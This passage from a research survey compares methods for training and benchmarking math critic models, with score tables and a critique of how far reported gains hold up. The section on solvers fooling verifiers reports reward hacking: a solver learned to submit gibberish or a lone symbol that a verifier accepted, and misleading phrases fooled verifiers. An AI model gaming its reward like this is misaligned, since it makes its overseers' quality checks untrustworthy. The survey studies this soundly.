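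The open model gpt-oss-20B was much better at deciding whether a whole solution was sound, where it scored 83.3, than at naming the first wrong step, where it scored 45.3. Part of that gap comes from the prompt, since the second score rose to 57.8 when the model labeled every step instead of giving only a step number. More reasoning also improved step labeling, from 59.7 at the model's lowest reasoning setting to 70.9 at its highest, but a vote over up to 16 quick attempts brought no real improvement.

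How easily critics found errors also depended on which model wrote the solution. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all found errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers. GPT-5 and Gemini missed the most errors in Gemini's solutions. Fan and colleagues didn't test TIPS on this benchmark, so it is unknown whether training on final answers helps there.

For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs in undergraduate and doctoral mathematics. Experts marked each proof as valid or invalid and explained its errors. They read past the first mistake, because it is often a slip in notation, and separated errors that ruin a proof from those that are easy to repair. Another model then compared each critic's reasons with the experts' analysis, and its judgments matched those of human graders 96.7% of the time.

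| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 30.7% |

GPT-5.5 gave bad or incomplete reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections. Verdict accuracy therefore overstates how well critics assess proofs, much as it does for answers. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly all for trivial omissions or unusual notation.

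Kong and colleagues compared how well 11 models solved and judged 31 doctoral-level problems. The ability to write proofs correlated with the ability to reject invalid ones (rank correlation 0.78), but only weakly with overall skill as a critic (0.21), because some of the best provers were too strict with valid proofs.

### Labels that replace the answer check

When there is no final answer to compare, someone has to decide whether the reasoning is sound. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, used experts for this and tried to use their time efficiently. A model first condensed each long solution into its essential steps, leaving out dead ends and repeated calculations. The critic then judged each summary several times. If it gave different indices for the first error, the case usually went to the experts, who labeled more than 40,000 solutions over several rounds.

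The critic's reward depends on the index as well as the verdict. The critic gets −1 if it is wrong about whether the solution contains an error. Otherwise it gets λ^d, where d is the distance between its index and the experts' and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, it gets 1 for an exact answer, 0.5 if it is off by one step, and 0.25 if it is off by two. This partial credit helps when exact answers are rare.

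The researchers set aside 2,200 of the labeled solutions as a test, OPV-Bench. The table shows how often three critics gave exactly the right index, or correctly reported no error, by a vote over eight attempts:

| Critic | ProcessBench | OPV-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the starting model | 75.8% | 61.7% |
| OPV | 80.9% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.2% | 56.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 scores slightly higher than OPV on ProcessBench but 15 points lower on OPV-Bench, so a critic's rank on the older ProcessBench may not carry over to harder problems. However, OPV has an advantage on OPV-Bench because its training data came from the same annotation process. Giving OPV the reference answer made almost no difference on ProcessBench but raised its accuracy on OPV-Bench from 71.9% to 78.9%. So on hard problems, even a critic trained on expert labels benefits considerably from the reference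 answer, which it wouldn't have in real use.

Wu and colleagues suggest that open reasoning models miss errors because their training rewarded only final answers. This is a guess, since they don't compare training methods. Most of that training also rewarded solving problems, whereas TIPS rewards judging solutions.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) replaced the answer check with expert scores for whole proofs. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a mostly sound one with small gaps gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. If the experts' score is s and the critic's is s′, the critic's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, provided its critique has the right format.

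This reward has the same weakness as verdict agreement, because a critic can give the right score while inventing the flaw. The researchers therefore had experts grade a sample of critiques, and trained a second critic, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Multiplying the reward by the meta-verifier's grade raised the average quality of the first critic's critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. The meta-verifier also measured that improvement, so the first critic may partly have learned to satisfy the meta-verifier.

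An experiment by Kong and colleagues gives a more independent estimate of what rewarding the reasons adds. They trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on expert-labeled proofs and tested it on 94 others, measuring only its verdicts:

| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |

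The verdict reward also works on proofs when experts supply the labels, but much of its effect was to make the critic stricter. Rewarding the critic's reasons improved its verdicts a little more, though with 94 proofs the difference is only a few cases. Training on more expert-labeled proofs, most of them invalid, made the critic even stricter. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs as valid examples corrected this and raised F1 to 79.1. Accepting a proof only when all eight separate critiques approved it raised F1 to 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. The test proofs were new to the critic, but it may have trained on other proofs of the same problems.

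Shao and colleagues eventually stopped using experts to label new proofs. Their critic writes many critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier checks every reported flaw several times. If enough of the critiques that assign the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw holds up, the proof gets a score of 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training. They report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no figure.

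Repeated checking works well for flaws that the critic sometimes detects. If each critique has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 independent critiques all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the critic never detects a certain kind of flaw, every critique approves the proof, and the procedure labels the flawed proof valid and trains the next critic on that label.

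## How far the reported gains hold up

A reported gain is usually a trained critic's score minus an untrained model's score. If the test underestimates what the untrained model can do, the gain looks larger than it is. Luck can also inflate the gain when the test is small.

### One untrained model, several scores

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 36.5 on the GSM8K subset of ProcessBench in *RL Tango*, but 42.9 in the evaluation that Yang and colleagues ran for DeepCritic. The averages over all four subsets happen to agree, because the DeepCritic evaluation gives this model lower scores on the Olympiad problems. For other untrained models the averages differ:

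| Untrained model | Tango paper | DeepCritic paper | RefCritic paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.1 | 19.6 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.6 | 32.7 | |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | | 52.4 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | | 61.3 | 67.5 |

The prompt probably explains much of this. Yang and colleagues rewrote the original ProcessBench prompt because models tended to answer with a step number and no reasoning. The rewritten prompt may be why the Llama model did so much better, but the 72B model did worse with it. Tang and colleagues kept the original prompt for RefCritic and used a second model to extract the step numbers, so badly formatted answers didn't lower the score.

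PRMs that output only numbers have no such prompt to vary. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K averages 56.5 in Fan and colleagues' table and 57.0 in the DeepCritic paper.

Tango's 11.3-point lead over Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct doesn't seem to depend on the prompt, since that model averages about 32.7 with either prompt. The paper's claim that its critic is the best of its size is weaker, because its table omits Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which is the same size and scores about 13 points higher. The paper also gives EurusPRM's average as 35.1, but the four scores average 38.4.

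### Did the TIPS critic learn to find errors or to stop complaining?

Before TIPS training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 70.1 on the MATH subset but only 52.1 on GSM8K. A model that solves most AIME problems should be able to check grade-school arithmetic, so the low GSM8K score needs an explanation other than weak math ability.

A score of about 52 could result from excessive strictness, for example if the model located 90% of the errors but accepted only 37% of the correct solutions. It could also result from formatting problems, for example if 40% of the model's outputs were unreadable and it judged 87% of the rest correctly.

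There is some evidence that the critic is too strict. Fan and colleagues prompt it to reject any paragraph that is "unsupported", and short grade-school solutions often leave out reasons. The untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct also scored lower on GSM8K (64.8) than on MATH (68.7), and Ding, Zhang and colleagues found that it flagged trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions.

TIPS raised the thinking model's score by 37.4 points on GSM8K and by 17.6 to 24.0 points on the other subsets. The largest gain was on the easiest problems, which should also have been the easiest to check. If the model was too strict beforehand, it could have made much of this gain just by flagging fewer correct solutions as wrong. Fan and colleagues report only F1 for each subset. Separate accuracies for correct and erroneous solutions, with a count of unreadable outputs, would show how much of the 24.9-point average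 gain came from finding errors better.

Yang and colleagues do publish the separate accuracies, and DeepCritic changed in the opposite direction. The table compares its untrained starting model with the version that had SFT and then reinforcement learning on human labels:

| Subset | Errors located | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29.0% → 60.9% | 82.4% → 94.3% |
| MATH | 23.2% → 64.3% | 86.0% → 84.2% |
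| OlympiadBench | 15.0% → 52.3% | 86.4% → 72.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 15.4% → 48.0% | 80.9% → 71.0% |

DeepCritic became stricter on the Olympiad subsets, but that alone can't explain the results in the first column. A critic that rejected every ten-step solution and guessed which step was wrong would be right about one time in ten. DeepCritic must have become much better at locating errors, though it also rejects more correct solutions to hard problems.

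### DeepCritic's lead shrinks with voting

The averages that Yang and colleagues report for DeepCritic include two other test sets, MR-GSM8K and PRM800K. Without them, the scores are slightly lower:

| Critic | Six test sets | ProcessBench only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 34.1 | 32.7 |
| After SFT | 54.1 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with automatic labels | 63.5 | 61.9 |
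| SFT, then reinforcement learning with human labels | 67.1 | 66.3 |

The total gain is 33.0 points on all six sets and 33.5 on ProcessBench alone, so it doesn't come from testing the critic on PRM800K, which also supplied its training data.

DeepCritic's lead over other critics is less secure. Yang and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has learned to reason at length but has had no critic training. They scored both models on a single attempt and then on a majority vote over eight attempts, averaging over all six sets:

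| Critic | One attempt | Vote over eight |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCritic, human labels | 67.1 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4 | 69.9 |

Voting cuts DeepCritic's lead over the distilled model from 3.7 points to 0.6. With voting, the distilled model is ahead on three of the six sets: MR-GSM8K and the GSM8K and MATH subsets of ProcessBench. DeepCritic is clearly ahead on the Olympiad subsets, by 2.6 and 5.1 points.

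Voting over several attempts removes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. The distilled model apparently makes more of these mistakes than the trained critic, so critic training may partly provide reliability that a reasoning model without it can get by voting. The training still saves computation each time someone uses the critic.

In Tang and colleagues' tests, the distilled model outscored DeepCritic even without voting, 67.5 to 65.6. DeepCritic's score was within a point of the one originally reported, so it replicates well. DeepCritic lost its lead because the distilled model scored 6.2 points higher under their procedure than in the original report.

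### Thirty problems

Tango doubled accuracy on AIME 2025 from 10% to 20%, but AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain is just three more correct answers. The solvers trained with and without the critic each answered every problem once using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. This makes the result repeatable, but a slightly different training run could still change a few answers.

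Suppose three answers changed, all in Tango's favor. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all three would have gone the same way one time in four. The larger MATH-500 test is more convincing because Tango's solver got 34 more of the 500 problems right. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms also produced gains on AIME 2025, of two and four problems. Tango probably improves the solver, but these tests can't establish that it doubles accuracy on hard problems.

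Tang and colleagues reduced this kind of noise for RefCritic by sampling 128 solutions to each AIME problem, or 3,840 for one year's exam, and averaging their results over 1,000 random draws from that pool. For a solver that is right 14.4% of the time, the standard error from sampling this many solutions is below 0.6 points, so luck in sampling can't explain the rise from 14.4% to 21.2% after critique and revision.

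But more solutions to the same 30 problems don't show whether the gain would hold on other problems. If most of the gain came from four or five of the 30, next year's exam could give a very different result. The similar gains on AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench make this less of a concern.

In DeepCritic's revision tests, a 72B solver revised its work after reading the critiques. On MATH-500, it corrected 35 wrong answers and made 10 right answers wrong, a net gain that would be very unlikely by chance. On the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, it corrected three and made one wrong, which is too few changes to rule out chance.

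Repeating a test can also change the score. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested one saved model twice on MATH-500, with four attempts at each problem, and got 74.85% and 73.90%. They attribute the difference to the generation software, which doesn't process batches exactly the same way each time. They treat differences of one or two points as unresolved unless a problem-by-problem comparison rules out chance.

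ProcessBench has 3,400 cases, so chance affects its scores less. If a critic with TIPS's best scores is about equally accurate on correct and erroneous solutions, the standard error of its average is roughly 0.7 points. Gains of 14 or 25 points are far larger than that, but a one-point lead over another critic could easily be chance.

### Better at finding errors, barely better at choosing answers

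Fan and colleagues also tested whether TIPS critics can pick the best of several solutions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated eight solutions to each problem in five test sets, and each critic chose one. TIPS critics first set aside the solutions whose final answers they judged wrong, then chose the remaining solution with the largest share of steps labeled correct.

| How the solution is chosen | Average accuracy |
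|---|---|
| Majority vote, no critic | 67.8% |
| SCAN's PRM | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, untrained | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, TIPS | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, untrained | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, TIPS | 73.3% |
| Perfect choice | 78.1% |

The last row is the highest accuracy possible, because in 21.9% of cases none of the eight solutions was right. The untrained thinking model already scored 5.0 points above voting, out of a maximum gain of 10.3. TIPS training, which had raised the model's ProcessBench score by 24.9 points, added 0.5 points here. Most of that gain came from Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, and accuracy on MATH fell by 0.1 points.

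The two results are compatible because choosing a solution doesn't require locating errors. Suppose a critic always judged the final answer correctly but also flagged one harmless step in every solution. Its ProcessBench F1 would be 0 because it would never accept a correct solution as free of errors, but it would still choose a right answer whenever there was one.

Choosing among eight solutions is also a relative judgment, so a critic that is too strict with all of them may still rank them in the right order. If TIPS mainly made the thinking model less strict, the gain should be large on ProcessBench and small when choosing among solutions, which is what Fan and colleagues found. The thinking model is also a much stronger solver than the 7B model it judged, so it could often choose well by working out the answer itself.

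Someone who only wants the best of eight answers gets almost as much from the untrained thinking model. Training is more likely to help someone who needs to know where a solution fails, such as a teacher or a researcher checking a proof. The small gain in picking the best answer doesn't show that the ProcessBench improvement is an artifact.

ProcessBench scores can overstate how well a critic understands mistakes. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes critics that identified the same wrong step as the human annotators without understanding the mistake. In one case, the critic correctly rejected step 2 of a problem about handshakes but then gave 22 as the corrected answer instead of 12. The researchers therefore gave credit only if the critic also supplied a correction that led to a valid solution.

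This rule excludes lucky guesses, but it also tests whether the critic can solve the problem, so a critic that finds the error but can't fix it would fail. Human review of the explanations avoids this problem. In Fan and colleagues' small sample, it lowered the success rate from 78% to 63%.

### When a solver learns to fool its verifier

ProcessBench consists of ordinary attempts at problems, written by solvers that were not trained to win approval from the critics now judging them. When a critic supplies the reward for training a solver, training reinforces any mistake that leads the critic to approve the solver's work.

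Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) saw this happen with an answer verifier in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. Their verifier had an easier task than a critic because it only had to decide whether a solver's answer matched a given reference answer. It judged only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The researchers first used a 1.5B reasoning model as the verifier without further training, then fine-tuned it for the task.

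Fine-tuning improved the verifier on a fixed set of answers. The share of right answers it recognized rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its approvals that were justified rose from 68% to 73%. It nevertheless worked less well as a reward for training a 7B solver:

| Source of the reward | Solver's best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0% |
| Rules and untrained verifier | 57.3% |
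| Rules and fine-tuned verifier | 55.6% |

After about 450 training iterations with the fine-tuned verifier, the solver's reward rose sharply, but its answers were getting worse according to GPT-4o, which the researchers used as an independent check. The solver had learned to submit a single symbol such as "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the verifier accepted.

Huang and colleagues then tried 13 such tricks on a range of verifiers. Misleading opening phrases fooled the untrained 1.5B model 21.7% of the time and the fine-tuned one 35.0% of the time. The researchers suspect that their solver was too weak to find the untrained model's weaknesses. Larger general models were usually harder to fool, although a 72B mathematics model accepted 12% of the bad answers on average.

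xVerify, which gives a judgment without written reasoning, resisted nearly all the tricks. When its 3B version supplied the reward, the solver didn't learn to exploit it. Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning gives a solver more to manipulate, because a misleading phrase can steer the reasoning before the verifier reaches its judgment.

This conflicts with *RL Tango*'s suggestion that written, randomly sampled judgments are harder to exploit than fixed scores. But xVerify had a reference answer to compare with, so its success doesn't show that number-only PRMs would be safe for judging whole solutions. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, solvers raised their PRM scores by writing long, repetitive solutions.

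A step critic may well be easier to exploit than an answer verifier, because it reads a whole solution instead of a short answer and usually has no reference to check against. Tango's design offers some protection, since the solver was also rewarded through the answer check and the critic kept learning. But the solver trained for at most 300 updates, and the exploit against Huang and colleagues' verifier appeared later than that. The set-ups differ too much to compare the update counts directly, but a longer run would be a better test.

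Fan and colleagues used TIPS critics to judge and choose solutions, not to train solvers. The critics' ProcessBench scores are therefore no evidence that they would stay reliable when used as a reward. One could test this by training a solver on a critic's judgments for many hundreds of updates while comparing the rewards with an independent check of the solver's answers.

### Judges that need no critic training

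Another way to get a critic is to prompt a stronger model. Agnihotri and Kapoor of FuturixAI tested a variant of this with a "decision model", which adds a trained component to a 27B Qwen model. It takes a question and a list of possible answers, such as "no error", "step 1" and "step 2", and assigns each answer a probability without generating text. FuturixAI trained it to make general decisions, without step labels.

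To reduce any preference for options near the top of the list, the program asks each question with the options in both orders and averages the results. It then calibrates the probability p that the final answer is right, so that answers rated at 80% are right about 80% of the time:

r = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

Here σ turns any number into a probability. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a = 1.036 and b = −0.556 on 1,024 labeled solutions. With these values, a raw probability of 50% becomes 36%.

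The decision model scored 76.4 on ProcessBench when it picked the first error from a list, and 77.0 when it judged one step at a time. Using 100 labeled solutions for calibration raised the second score to 77.2. An ordinary judge built on the same 27B model scored 69.6 when it picked from the list, also without writing anything. The table sets these scores beside others from Fan and colleagues' tests:

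| Critic | Training as a math critic | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | none | 63.8 |
| Ordinary 27B judge | none | 69.6 |
| 27B decision model | none | 76.4–77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, TIPS | 3,200 outcome labels | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | none | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | none | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, TIPS | 3,200 outcome labels | 85.2 |
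| o1-mini | none | 87.9 |

The two papers use different prompts and procedures, so gaps of a few points between their results mean little, but the overall pattern is still informative. TIPS brings a 4B model up to or past much larger models that were only prompted, which is useful when computation is limited. No critic trained with TIPS beats o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024 and the best prompted critic in the table. o1-mini also beats the newer GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude Opus 4.7, which suggests that long reasoning or the test set-up matters as much here as general ability.

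Agnihotri and Kapoor also used their decision model to train Qwen3-1.7B as a solver, without reference answers. After 100 updates, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when training on the answer check. Random rewards gave 72.8%, so the training procedure alone doesn't explain the improvement. The ordinary 27B judge, calibrated in the same way, gave 75.5%, and its difference from the decision model could be due to chance.

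The solver showed no sign of exploiting the judge, as the average reward stayed slightly below the solver's true accuracy throughout. But 100 updates is a short run, and a 1.7B solver may be too weak to find the flaws in a 27B judge. The decision model was also overconfident on problems that the solver usually got wrong, giving answers an average 28% chance of being right when only 17% were. On those problems, training with the decision model alone reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% with the answer check. Each reward was tested in only one training run.

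### Small models, an aging test and few reruns

The main critics in TIPS, DeepCritic, Tango and RefCritic have between 4 and 14 billion parameters. Larger models such as Qwen3-30B-Thinking start from higher scores, so they have less room to improve on ProcessBench. It is still unknown whether verdict training would help them on harder tests.

Many of these critics also started from Qwen models, which is a concern because some studies have found that even random rewards can improve Qwen's performance in math. Fan and colleagues report that TIPS also raised ProcessBench scores for Llama-based and SmolLM models, so its effect isn't limited to Qwen.

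Zheng and colleagues first posted ProcessBench on 9 December 2024. The Qwen3 models used for TIPS date from July 2025, so their training data could have included ProcessBench problems or labels. The thinking model scored 52.1 on GSM8K before critic training, which would be surprising if it had memorized the labels, but familiarity with the problems could still make wrong answers easier to recognize. Label errors also matter more as scores approach 90, because a critic can lose points for correctly judging a mislabeled solution.

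Agnihotri and Kapoor checked their decision model without an old test set or expert labels. They had it flag the first error in each of 800 wrong solutions from their solver. The solver then finished each solution four times from just before the flagged step and four times from just after it. It succeeded in 13.3% of attempts from before the step and 6.9% from after. For steps chosen at random, the rates were 9.1% and 9.7%. The flagged steps were therefore often harmful, although this test shares the weaknesses of Monte Carlo labels.

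Outside researchers have rerun a few published critics, including DeepCritic. ThinkPRM-14B scored 63.3 in Tang and colleagues' tests but 59.1 in Fan and colleagues' table. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured 73.0 for the number-only Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, close to the published 73.5. The TIPS scores available so far come from the team that developed it. The most useful rerun would repeat the thinking model's training and report how often the model accepts correct solutions before and after.
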